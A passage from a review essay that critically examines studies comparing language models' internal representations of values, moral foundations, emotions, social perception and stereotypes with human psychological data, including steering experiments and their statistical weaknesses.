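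Two other checks went better. With a fresh sample of 200 examples per value, SAS scored 0.45 and CAA 0.44 on Qwen, so the gap between them in the main results was mostly sampling noise. The second check addressed a possible flaw in the original vectors. People had written most of the value-expressing answers and a model had written the neutral ones, so the vectors could have picked up the difference between human and machine prose. The researchers had one model paraphrase every question and both answers, and the scores hardly changed, with SAS at 0.44 and CAA at 0.46.

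Paraphrasing keeps the content, though, so a paraphrased argument about hospitals still mentions hospitals. The study has no baseline built from words alone, such as the static embeddings Hollowell used for emotions, so it is unclear how much of the value map comes from the vocabulary of the arguments.

### Larger models and tuned models

Scores rise with model size. With CAA, they go from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion in the Qwen3.5 family, and from 0.13 at 1 billion to 0.41 at 12 billion in Gemma 3. Abootorabi and colleagues also conclude that newer model families generally organize values more faithfully, partly because Llama 3.1-8B scores 0.37 and Qwen3.5-9B scores 0.46. However, in their comparison of methods, the same Llama model scores 0.50, also with CAA, which would put it ahead of Qwen. They do not explain the discrepancy, which is larger than many of the differences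 between models that they interpret.

Instruction tuning lowered the score for all seven methods and for raw activations. The drop of 0.22 for CAA is much larger than anything Hollowell found for valence or arousal. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the methods share the same texts, so the result is a single observation about how Alibaba tuned one model. That is too little evidence to conclude that tuning generally damages value geometry.

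### One set of axes that recovers the circle and one that does not

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied Schwartz's original ten values, mainly in three instruction-tuned models. The researchers gave each model questions from real users, both with and without an instruction to prioritize a particular value. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged which answers expressed the value. For each value and condition, the researchers then took the difference of means between the answers that expressed the value and those that did not.

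This gave every value two vectors, one "intrinsic" and one "prompted", which the researchers split into a shared axis and a difference axis. If the two vectors have the same length, the shared axis runs midway between them and is perpendicular to the difference axis. In Qwen2.5-7B, a plot of the ten shared axes groups the values into the four broad domains at the ends of Schwartz's two axes. A plot of the difference axes shows no such pattern. Since the same questions, judge and subtraction produced both sets, the method does not automatically produce a circle. The difference axes would not be expected to form one anyway, because they describe how an explicit instruction changes an answer.

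Han and colleagues then rotated and scaled the shared axes to fit the theoretical circle. The table gives the resulting R² for the ten values, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Model | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled value labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

In two of the three models, random directions fit the circle almost as well as the shared axes, with overlapping 95% intervals, even though random directions contain no information about values. A real match should beat both random directions and shuffled labels, because both baselines break the link between a value and its place on the circle. Han and colleagues emphasize that the shared axes clearly beat shuffled labels, but the axes convincingly beat both baselines only in Qwen2.5-7B.

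The fit looks much better for the four broad domains, with R² between 0.60 and 0.71, but random directions also reach 0.53 to 0.56. Four points can be ordered around a circle in only three distinct ways, so a random arrangement has the right order a third of the time. Ten points can be ordered in 181,440 ways, which makes the order of the ten values a much more demanding prediction, and the evidence for it is weak. The weak result is consistent with the lower scores that Abootorabi and colleagues found after instruction tuning, although the fitting method here also keeps only two dimensions of the map.

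### A randomly ordered circle

Shuffling the labels amounts to comparing a model with a circle in the wrong order. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, used such a circle as a control when testing whether the Schwartz order helps a program detect values in text. They trained a small classifier on 44,758 sentences that annotators had labelled with 19 values. They built in the Schwartz circle in two ways, and repeated each with a random order and with distances based on which labels tend to occur together.

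The first way was to penalize the classifier during training whenever it gave probability to values far around the circle from the correct ones. Accuracy was measured by F1, which is high only if a program finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. F1 was 0.296 with Schwartz's order, 0.295 with the random order and 0.293 without any penalty. The random order also reduced errors on the far side of Schwartz's circle slightly more than his own order did. So any benefit in training did not come from Schwartz's order.

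The second way left the trained classifier alone and adjusted its final labels, encouraging neighbouring values to appear together and discouraging opposites. The true order did best in all five runs, lowering an incoherence score for sets of labels from 0.563 to 0.548, while the random order and the co-occurrence distances barely changed it. However, Yeste and Rosso define this score by the true circle, so an adjustment based on that circle has an obvious advantage. A fairer control would have scored the random-order version by its own circle. The versions differed by no more than 0.001 on F1, which doesn't depend on how the values are ordered. That may be partly because only about 6% of the test sentences have more than one value, which leaves little for any ordering to improve.

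Yeste and Rosso's evidence is about labels for sentences, and they did not examine the geometry of the classifier's activations. Their evidence does show how easily a theory can appear better than the alternatives when the measure used to compare them is based on that same theory.

### Two studies of moral foundations

Two 2026 studies of moral concepts in language models mostly measured different things, and their results are similar where they overlap, although their conclusions seem to disagree. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models and concluded that the models' moral geometry aligns with human judgments. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied three models from the Allen Institute for AI and found no evidence of the individualizing and binding groups that moral foundations theory predicts.

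Yu and colleagues started with published one-sentence descriptions of moral violations. They used GPT-5 mini to write more, until each of five moral foundations had about 200, and asked experts to check the results. For each foundation, their main vector is the average activation for its violations minus the average for breaches of ordinary social norms, such as bad manners. They then took Reddit posts that readers had labelled with a single foundation and measured how far each post's activation pointed along the matching vector.

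The human side of this comparison is therefore the readers' labels. A care vector passes the test if posts labelled "care" score higher on it than non-moral posts do. How people relate care to loyalty does not affect the result. One measure is the AUC, the probability that a random labelled post scores higher than a random non-moral one. Guessing would give 0.5. Every foundation exceeded 0.55 in every base model, but the average for the best base model was only 0.66. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers considered only layers where the labelled posts scored higher than the non-moral ones, then reported the layer with the widest separation. In the base version of Llama 3.1-8B, the labelled posts scored lower in a third of the layers.

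Yu and colleagues describe the models' moral concepts as "isomorphic to human judgment", but an isomorphism preserves the relations among items, which this test did not measure. They did examine those relations in an appendix, by measuring how well the models separated each pair of foundations, and the results do not match the theory. Loyalty and authority almost coincide in all 14 models. Fairness is closer to authority than to care in 12 of them, although the theory groups fairness with care as individualizing foundations. Sanctity is well separated from every other foundation in 12, although the theory groups it with loyalty and authority as binding foundations.

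Reblitz-Richardson's similarities show much the same arrangement, at least at layer 7 of the smallest model. Loyalty and authority have the highest cosine of any pair, 0.33. Fairness is slightly closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26), and care and sanctity are the foundations least similar to the rest. The average cosine is 0.265 within the predicted groups and 0.260 between them. Six foundations are too few for a significant result, so the lack of one does not rule the groups out, but the difference at this layer is very small. At every layer of this model, the predicted split ranked fourth or lower among the ten possible splits.

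The two studies still differ on care and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson found them in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, and suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. In most of the models that Yu and colleagues studied, care and sanctity are separate from each other and from the rest.

Abootorabi and colleagues also tested moral foundations and did find the predicted groups, though only weakly.

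| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson | Abootorabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, from four families | Three, from one developer | Two |
| Foundations | Five | Six, including liberty | Six, with fairness split into equality and proportionality |
| Texts for each foundation | About 200 short descriptions | 40 sentence pairs | 200 Reddit posts |
| What they subtract | Breaches of social norms | Matched neutral sentences | Neutral answers to the same question |
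| Predicted groups | Not found | Not found, in a weak test | Within-group cosines higher by 0.04 to 0.10 |

This result may be compatible with the other two. In the revised theory, proportionality belongs to the binding group, so part of what used to be fairness is now grouped with authority, as it is in the models. The binding group also supplies six of the seven within-group pairs. Suppose proportionality, loyalty and authority had cosines of 0.3 with one another and every other pair had a cosine of 0. The within-group average would be 0.9/7, or about 0.13, and the between-group average would be 0. The test would then find the predicted groups, even though care was unrelated to equality and purity was unrelated to any of the others.

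Yu and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Tuning made care much easier to separate from non-moral text in Llama 3.1-8B and sanctity easier to separate in Mistral-7B, but it made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. In the two Llama models, tuning also nearly eliminated the layers with the wrong order. The effect of tuning on moral concepts therefore depends on the developer, which is another reason not to generalize from the single Qwen pair in the values study.

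### What the moral foundations share

Reblitz-Richardson's main finding is that the moral foundations share a component. The average cosine between foundations is 0.26, compared with 0.013 for the matched non-moral concepts. Resampling the sentence pairs gives a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.24 for the gap. The non-moral probes reached 100% accuracy, so a failure to learn does not explain their low cosine. The study by Yu and colleagues could easily have missed a component like this, because subtracting breaches of social norms removes whatever those breaches share with moral violations.

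The control rules out the possibility that any six probes trained this way would point in similar directions. It is weaker evidence that the component shared by the moral probes is itself moral. The six foundations all belong to one category, whereas the non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, have nothing obvious in common. Six kinds of sport or illness would probably share a component too, and would make a more demanding comparison. Reblitz-Richardson also mentions a control that could show whether the component is merely emotional, using emotionally charged but non-moral concepts, but did not run it.

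The component appears early in training. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average cosine is 0.06 before training, 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.34 after 5,000, then slowly falls to 0.29 by step 36,000. The component formed while accuracy on the foundations was still improving, which suggests that it depends on fairly simple regularities in text.

Reblitz-Richardson also extracted directions from 30 of the published descriptions that Yu and colleagues used as their starting point. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the direction for each foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the direction for the same foundation from the original sentences. This is well above chance, which would give about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.016. But different foundations from the original sentences had an average cosine of 0.41 with one another at a nearby layer. Directions for different foundations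 from the same texts were thus more alike than directions for the same foundation from different texts. Noise must account for some of this, because there were only five descriptions per foundation. The comparison between the two sets of texts also covered only matching foundations, so even the modest agreement could come from the component that all the foundations share instead of anything specific to loyalty or care.

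### When psychologists dispute the theory

Abootorabi and colleagues note that psychologists recover the Schwartz circle only approximately from questionnaires. A model that arranged values exactly as people do would therefore not match the circle perfectly, and a model that scores slightly higher than another could be less similar to people. Coelho and colleagues' data on what values mean to people would be a better target for comparison.

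Moral foundations theory is more controversial. Its proponents have changed both the list of foundations and which foundations belong to each group. Yu and colleagues explain that a rival theory reduces moral judgment to perceived harm, and that studies across societies have found no single grouping of the foundations that holds everywhere. So when a model does not show the individualizing and binding groups, comparing it with the theory alone cannot show whether the model differs from people or the theory is wrong about people.

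Yu and colleagues note that fairness does not consistently go with care in some non-Western samples either, so the models' arrangement may have human counterparts. This is a reasonable point, but if human populations vary enough, almost any arrangement will resemble that of some population, which makes a match easy to claim. To avoid this, researchers would need to choose the population before looking at the model's arrangement.

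Yu and colleagues also argue that models separate the moral foundations, and that this supports theories with several moral dimensions over the theory based on harm. This inference is doubtful. A model that predicts text would have to distinguish disobeying a boss from desecrating a grave even if people condemned both acts for the same reason, because different words follow each.

### When the theory is in the training data

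Descriptions of both theories are probably in the models' training data, and the studies' materials can also introduce the theories into the results. Han and colleagues included definitions of the values in their instructions to the model, and used a second model, probably also trained on descriptions of the theory, to judge the answers. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to follow the definitions of the foundations, and Reblitz-Richardson used sentences that Claude wrote for each foundation. About 3% of the examples that Abootorabi and colleagues used come from psychological questionnaires, which may also be in the training data.

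Neither Reblitz-Richardson nor Yu and colleagues found the individualizing and binding groups of moral foundations theory. This is some reassurance that the vectors don't mainly reflect descriptions of the theory. Those descriptions routinely explain the two groups, so if the vectors mainly reflected them, the groups should be among the first things to appear.

The values studies don't provide that reassurance, because their best maps do lean towards the theory. Larger models match the circle better, which could be because they represent the relations between values more accurately or because they have memorized more psychology.

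In a small experiment, Yeste and Rosso asked Qwen2.5-72B to label sentences with values, first giving it definitions of the 19 values and then adding a description of the theory's circle. Adding the description made the model's labels more coherent with the circle (the score fell from 0.576 to 0.563, where lower is more coherent), but it did not improve their agreement with the human annotators' labels (F1 fell from 0.243 to 0.240).

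## The evidence on social and other abstract concepts

Studies of concepts such as justice, sympathy and friendliness usually compare models with people's actual answers, which is a better test than the theorist's diagram used in most studies of values. But most of these studies also rely on the model's answers to questions instead of reading its activations, and how well those answers match people's depends heavily on the question.

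### Rating a word and saying what it brings to mind

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models two tasks that psychologists had already given to people. In one, a rating task, the model sees a word such as "sympathy" and a statement such as "I relate this word with human emotion", and answers from 1 to 7. Other statements concern topics such as colour, sound and morality.

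In the generation task, the model gets only a word and lists four things it associates with it. The instructions give "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example for sympathy. A coder sorts the answers into categories. In this example, a hug is sensorimotor (something people sense or do), friends are social, joy is an internal state, and the sun is a verbal association. Ten repetitions give 40 answers per word, and the share of answers in each category determines the word's position on the map.

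The two tasks have 93 words and three categories in common. Averaged over the 21 models, the match with people was:

| Score | Rating | Generating |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across words, averaged over categories | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| The same, as a share of the human ceiling | 78% | 32% |
| RSA | 0.49 | 0.10 |

RSA makes the contrast look starker than the correlations do, partly for a mathematical reason. If two sets of normally distributed coordinates correlate at r, the squared distances between items correlate at r². A correlation of 0.31 should therefore give an RSA score of roughly 0.10, which is what Chlapanis and colleagues found. The low RSA score reflects the same disagreement as the correlation, and the comparison with the human ceiling is a better guide to the size of that disagreement.

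The models differed from people mainly in describing internal states less often. These descriptions made up 32.5% of people's answers, compared with 8% to 14% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Verbal associations made up 26% of people's answers and 45% to 48% of the models'. The models also put emotional content on different words than people did. Larger models generally did better in the rating task, but not in this one. Here, the best scores over all 293 words were 0.375 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.373 for Qwen3 8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters.

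Changing the instructions helped only a little. Asking what an ordinary person would associate with the word raised Claude's score from 0.27 to 0.34, while asking the models to recall personal experiences lowered all three scores. Base versions of two small models scored somewhat higher than the instruction-tuned versions on the same prompt (for Qwen3 8B, 0.45 versus 0.36), so tuning may partly explain the low scores.

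It is clearer that the gap exists than how large it is. One reason is that people responded to German words, while the models responded to English translations. The human ceiling of 0.97 may also be too high, because it was estimated from only 40 answers per word. In a second experiment, with about 140 human answers per word, the ceiling was 0.92. But the best model in that experiment still reached only 0.37 on abstract words, so a lower ceiling would not close the gap. The scores also barely changed when two of the researchers recoded three models' answers by hand, instead of using a language model as the coder.

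Some of the missing information is present inside the models. In two Gemma 3 models, Chlapanis and colleagues looked for sparse-autoencoder features that tracked the human ratings just before the model listed properties. For most kinds of rating, the best feature correlated with the human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Picking the best of many features inflates these figures, but they suggest that a model can represent how emotional a word is and still not mention emotion when describing it.

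This matters for the emotion studies because they resemble the rating task. Researchers choose the emotions and the human scales in advance, then look for the corresponding pattern in the model. A good match shows that the model has the distinctions the researchers tested, but not that it relies on them when it isn't prompted to.

### Idioms, sarcasm and slang

A model can also agree with people on average but disagree about individual cases. For *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) collected 240 sentences of six kinds, including idioms ("bite the bullet"), sarcasm and Gen Z slang ("this food is gas"). Half were altered versions that lacked the defining feature, such as "eat the bullet". The researchers asked 211 students and several models to rate sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions,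 such as whether the sentence was sarcastic.

They calculated a "surface" score by averaging the ratings for each kind of sentence, then correlating the human and model averages across the 40 questions. For RSA, they treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a point and compared the distances between sentences. They used two prompts. The plain prompt matched the students' instructions, and the stricter prompt also required a number from 1 to 10 and a one-sentence reason.

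| Model | Surface, plain prompt | RSA, plain prompt | Surface, stricter prompt | RSA, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The gap between the scores is weak evidence for Bollepally and colleagues' conclusion that similar answers can come from differently organized representations, though the conclusion may be true. The surface score has an advantage regardless of structure, because averaging over many sentences cancels out errors on individual ones. Comparing distances also lowers a correlation, as it did in the generation task. Two groups of people with the same concepts could show a gap too if their answers varied somewhat at random.

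RSA agreement between two halves of the human group is the baseline for judging GPT-4's score of 0.63, but the paper gives this baseline as 0.95 to 1.00 in one passage and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. GPT-4's score is far below the first range but not very far below the second.

Llama's results give a clearer reason for caution. Under the stricter prompt, its surface score hardly changed, but its RSA score fell from 0.49 to 0.19. Because a small change in wording rearranged the sentences on its map, it is hard to treat either arrangement as a property of the model rather than of the prompt.

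The larger Gemma models show no steady improvement. The newest and largest model did better on sarcasm and slang than the one before it, while RSA scores for emotional sentences ranged from 0.70 down to 0.31. The models come from three generations, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size from those of changes in training.

### One speaker and 22 listeners

Researchers can also compare meanings through brain activity, which should be partly similar in people who understand each other. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) recorded the brain activity of a Mandarin speaker telling eight stories, then of 22 people listening to them. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields the brain produces.

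Twenty other people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions, such as space, emotion, animacy (how alive something is) and socialness. The researchers used the ratings to estimate which part of the speaker's brain activity followed each dimension. They then tested how well that part predicted the listeners' activity, after allowing for the sounds of speech. As in the rating task above, the comparison therefore uses the models' ratings rather than their activations.

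All five models' ratings predicted the listeners' brain activity about as well as the human ratings did, and were about as good at predicting which listeners had understood the stories best. But Hong and colleagues found that these similar overall results hid differences between the model and human ratings in how the ten dimensions related to one another across pairs of brain regions. The stronger GPT models were closer to the human pattern than GPT-3.5 was, and animacy was the dimension furthest from its human position.

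The researchers conclude that models capture emotion, animacy and socialness only partially, perhaps because people learn these from bodily and social experience. The evidence on emotion does not clearly support this. They measured convergence as

convergence = R² (human ratings alone) / R² (human ratings plus one model dimension)

where R² is the share of listeners' brain activity that the ratings predict. Emotion scored lowest because the models' emotion ratings improved the prediction beyond what human ratings could do alone. That is a difference from the human ratings, but it means the models' ratings contained something relevant to human brains that the human ratings had missed. Random emotion ratings would have added nothing and scored about 1, the value for perfect convergence. The measure cannot tell a dimension that matches people from one that is useless, so it needs a direct comparison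 of the ratings beside it.

### Close to everyone and typical of no one

All these comparisons use human averages, and a model can be very close to an average without resembling a population. Durstewitz tested this with 25 normatively sensitive concepts, including suicide, addiction and gender. The human answers came from an online study in which people gave the first three words each cue brought to mind. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same task 20 times per concept.

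For 22 of the 25 concepts, the model's answers were closer to a given person's than other people's answers were. Gender and addiction showed no significant difference, and the result was reversed for suicide, possibly because safety training affects what the model will say about it. Yet the model's answers varied less than people's on every concept.

These results fit together, because the average is a good place to be close to everyone. Let s² be the average squared distance between a person's answer and the group's average. Two people chosen at random differ from the average independently, so the squared distance between them is 2s² on average. If the model's typical answer is a distance b from the group's average, and its own answers vary around that point by v², its average squared distance from a person is

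b² + v² + s²

This is less than 2s² whenever b² + v² is less than s². So a model that hardly varies can be nearly as far from the average as a typical person is and still be closer to people than they are to one another.

Suppose half the population is at −1 on some question and half is at 1. The average squared distance between two random people is about 2. A model that always answers 0 has a squared distance of 1 from everyone, so by this measure it is closer to people than they are to each other on average. It also matches the population's average answer exactly. But nobody holds that view, and the model's answer doesn't show that the population is split into two groups.

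A representative model would give minority answers about as often as people do. Raising the randomness of a model's output would make its answers vary more, but not necessarily in the ways that people's answers do.

The distances also depend on Durstewitz's sentence encoder, which is itself a language model. If the encoder places common associations close together and unusual ones far apart, it will favour a model that gives common answers. The measure of variation, the standard deviation of the distances between answers, is also indirect. It averaged 0.012 for the model and 0.042 for people, but a group whose members all disagreed by the same amount would score zero. The average distance between the model's answers would be easier to interpret.

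Durstewitz calls the test, which covers one model, a proof of concept. Its result and the poor scores in the generation task, where people and models also listed whatever came to mind, can both hold, because a model could give typical answers for each concept and still mention emotion too rarely or for the wrong concepts. When Chlapanis and colleagues pooled the answers of all 21 models, the match with people rose only to 0.39, so a lack of variety in the answers does not explain the poor scores.

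### Warmth and competence

Psychologists commonly describe people's impressions of others in terms of *warmth*, how friendly and trustworthy someone seems, and *competence*, how able they seem to act on their intentions. The *stereotype content model*, which Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002, places social groups on these two axes. Many groups are stereotyped as high on one and low on the other, such as warm but incompetent.

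The axes overlap with those used for emotion. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) notes that earlier researchers considered valence the largest component of warmth. A model that matched people's warmth ratings might therefore be capturing little more than which words are pleasant.

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked 97 people and three models to rate seven groups on warmth and competence, from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 put the groups in much the same relative positions as people did. Women scored highest on warmth and men on competence, with gay men, lesbians and bisexual people near the middle. Gemini 1.5 differed more, and gave low scores on one trait to groups that scored high on the other.

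Average ratings ran from about 2 to 4 for people but only from about 3 to 4 for the models, so the models gave noticeably higher ratings to the groups that people rated lowest. Correlation doesn't measure this difference. If people rate three groups 2, 3 and 4 and a model rates them 3, 3.5 and 4, the correlation is exactly 1, and so is the correlation between the two tables of distances. With only seven groups, a rank correlation would also have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual level.

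The models and the human participants differed more clearly in their free answers than in their ratings. When asked for words that reflect how society sees nonbinary people, the participants most often gave "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak", while GPT-3.5 gave "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive". The models may have learned the harsher stereotypes but avoid stating them. They often refused to use negative terms, so in one task the researchers gave them only positive terms, while people could choose positive or negative ones.

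Evidence from activations supports the idea that models encode more about a writer than their answers show. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, had three open models write messages from users with specified traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They then showed each model its own messages and asked for its impression of the writer. When the question was about "me", the models nearly always answered positively, and their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. When it was about the author of a text, accuracy on warmth rose to between 62% and 81%. Linear probes on the activations reached 80% to 90% accuracy for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence.

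The probes recovered traits that the models had been told to portray, so the result mainly concerns each model's consistency with itself. Four human annotators generally agreed with the intended traits when they compared pairs of messages. But a classifier that used only word counts did much better on warmth than on competence, which suggests that vocabulary alone accounts for a good deal of the warmth signal. Separate probes for warmth and competence also don't test whether a model arranges social groups as people do.

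### When the match is a stereotype

Researchers often call a close match with people "alignment", a word that also means making AI systems behave as intended. For stereotypes, the two meanings can conflict. Ostrow and Lopez asked participants how society views each group, not what they believed themselves, so a model with a perfect score would have accurately reproduced society's prejudices. The models' ratings covered a narrower range than people's, which made the match worse, but many people would consider that an improvement.

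A model can describe a stereotype without applying it, and one that can describe how society sees nonbinary people is more useful to someone studying discrimination. But when Ostrow and Lopez also asked the models for stories and character descriptions, without mentioning society's views, some of the same stereotypes appeared. Women were often nurturing, men grew stronger and more confident, and the stories about bisexual and nonbinary characters focused on rejection and hardship.

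In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models to rate people from China's 34 provincial-level regions on traits related to warmth and competence. The models largely agreed with one another about competence, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. This doesn't show that they agree with people, but most of the models also showed a pattern familiar from human stereotypes, in which regions rated higher on competence tended to be rated lower on warmth.

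The researchers then had the models choose between pairs of candidates identical except for their region, in nine situations such as hiring and university admission. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and situation, candidates from one region won every comparison and candidates from another won none. The models had to pick someone, so even a slight but consistent preference could produce this result. It could have the same effect if an employer used a model to choose between equally qualified applicants.

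## Whether the geometry drives what the model does

A model could arrange emotions as people do without using that arrangement to produce its output. Its fear vector might be active on a frightening story while its answer depended on something else in the text. Similarity matrices can't show whether the model uses the arrangement, so researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

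### What an intervention adds

The text a model reads affects both its activations and its answer, so the two can be correlated even if neither influences the other. An intervention changes only the activation and keeps the text the same, so any difference in the answer must come from that change. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) starts from the view that explaining an outcome means finding what makes a difference to it. On that view, a correlation between a model's geometry and human ratings doesn't explain the model's behaviour until someone shows that changing the activations changes the behaviour.

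One kind of intervention removes information. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the direction that carried a feature, deleted that direction and measured how much worse the model did. If the model does just as well without it, the probe has found information that the model doesn't need for the task.

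Steering adds something instead:

1. Run the model on a prompt up to a chosen layer, where its activation is h.
2. Replace h with h + αv, where v is the concept vector and α sets the strength.
3. Let the remaining layers process the altered activation as usual.
4. Compare the output with the output for the same prompt without the addition.

Researchers usually repeat this with several strengths, including negative ones, which push the model away from the concept.

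### Emotion vectors and preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors affect which activities Claude says it prefers. They wrote 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between every pair by answering A or B. They summarized the choices with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead normally means ten-to-one odds of winning. The trust activity scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and the fraud scored 583.

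Before steering, how strongly the "blissful" vector activated on an activity's description correlated at 0.71 with the activity's rating. For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74. The researchers then steered half of the activities with one of 35 emotion vectors at a time, adding the vector only while the model read those activities' descriptions. "Blissful" raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Against an unsteered activity that had started with the same rating, a steered activity would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, those that had correlated more positively with ratings before steering tended to raise ratings more when added (r = 0.85).

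This is good evidence that the vectors influence the model's stated preferences. The model answered with a letter, so a vector could not change its choice just by making happy words more likely. But the intervention was large (half the typical length of an activation, across several layers), so it may have put the model in states it never reaches on its own.

The result is weaker evidence about the arrangement of the 171 emotions. For a small push, the change in any smoothly varying output is approximately

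change ≈ α (g · v)

where g is the direction in which that output rises fastest. If preference depends mostly on one such direction, vectors that point along it will both correlate with preference and raise it, which is enough to produce the 0.85. The direction is probably close to valence. The experiment therefore supports the claim that pleasantness matters to the model's choices, but the result would be much the same if the model had fear and anger in the wrong places relative to each other. The researchers also chose the 35 vectors to include both strong positive and strong negative correlations, which tends to make a correlation across them higher.

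*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* steered Llama 3.1-8B in 12 directions around the plane formed by valence (pleasantness) and arousal (intensity), using 130 emotionally neutral prompts, and had another model rate the resulting text from 1 to 5. Steering towards pleasantness raised the valence rating by up to 0.75, and steering the opposite way lowered it by up to 0.73. The arousal rating rose by 0.50 in one direction but fell by only 0.16 in the other. Steering towards either end of the valence axis also raised arousal, much as people tend to rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant words as intense.

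The smooth change around the circle is weak evidence about geometry, because any two vectors with separate effects would produce something similar. If one vector made text more formal and another made it longer, mixing them in different proportions would also change the output smoothly around a circle, but this wouldn't show that formality and length form a human-like map. The departures from a simple mixture are more informative, since the method doesn't require strongly positive or negative valence to raise arousal. They could still come from vocabulary, because words for strong feelings tend to sound intense.

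### Steering one value and measuring the others

Abootorabi and colleagues came closer to testing relations between concepts. They steered the model towards each of the 20 values in turn and measured how often it chose a value-expressing answer over a neutral one, for that value and for the other 19. If the Schwartz circle shapes the model's behaviour, steering towards benevolence should increase its choice of universalism answers more than its choice of power answers.

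Some vectors strongly affect every value, and some values are easy to raise. The researchers therefore subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average gain of each value, then checked whether the remaining effects declined with distance around the circle. A perfect decline scores 1. On Qwen3.5-9B, the four methods based on comparing activations scored 0.33 to 0.83, and the three that optimize a vector for its effect on the answers scored 0.08 to 0.20. On Llama 3.1-8B, the comparison methods scored 0.43 to 0.99, and the optimized vectors scored below zero. The score is based on the ranking of only ten distances, so random orderings would have a standard deviation of 0.33. Chance could therefore explain a score of 0.33, but it would rarely produce scores near 1.

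The paper concludes that steering raises compatible values and suppresses opposing ones. These scores can't show whether opposing values fell, because the average change has been subtracted from each score. Suppose steering towards benevolence raises universalism by 8 percentage points and power by 2. Subtracting the average of 5 gives +3 for universalism and −3 for power, although power went up. The scores do show that compatible values gained more than opposing ones, as the theory predicts.

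The researchers pooled results from seven methods on two models. A method's match with the circle had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how well its effects followed the circle, compared with 0.78 for its success at steering the intended value. That difference of 0.06 means little with 14 data points. Much of the 0.84 also comes from the gap between the two kinds of method. All eight results from comparison methods match the circle better than all six from optimized vectors, and the paper reports that the two kinds also separate cleanly on how well their effects follow the circle. This separation alone would give a rank correlation of about 0.74, even if the two measures were unrelated within each kind.

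Some agreement between geometry and transfer also follows from how steering works. By the formula above, adding either of two nearly identical vectors must have nearly the same effect on every value. A human-like arrangement of the vectors therefore tends to produce a human-like pattern of effects when a researcher adds them one at a time. This can help researchers predict the side effects of steering, but it doesn't show that the model uses the distances between values when nobody is steering it.

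Overlapping labels in the texts could also explain the transfer. A vector built partly from arguments that also express neighbouring values should help with those values whether or not the model links them. The researchers used different samples and fewer multiple labels to check the geometry of the vectors, but not the transfer. The transfer scores are also noisy because each value has only 20 test questions, a tenth of its 200 examples, so one changed answer shifts the score by five percentage points.

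### Moral vectors and questionnaires

Yu and colleagues steered 14 models with vectors for five moral foundations and measured the effect on a standard moral questionnaire. They applied each vector at seven strengths, from −20% to +20% of the typical length of an activation. They scored each answer as the average of the options from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose steadily and almost linearly with steering strength.

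The count is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers tried every layer and, of those that passed the test for a straight, rising line, reported the one with the steepest rise. A combination therefore passed if any layer did. Small pushes in almost any direction produce roughly straight-line responses, so a random vector would have about an even chance of producing a rising line at a given layer. If a model's layers amounted to only five independent tries, random vectors would pass in about 68 of 70 cases.

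The size of the response is better evidence, and it varies widely. The reported slope implies a rise of about half a point at the strongest push for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, but only about 0.03 of a point for the base version. Measuring only the matching foundation also can't show whether the vector is specific to that foundation, because a vector that raised the model's ratings of every statement would pass the test for all five.

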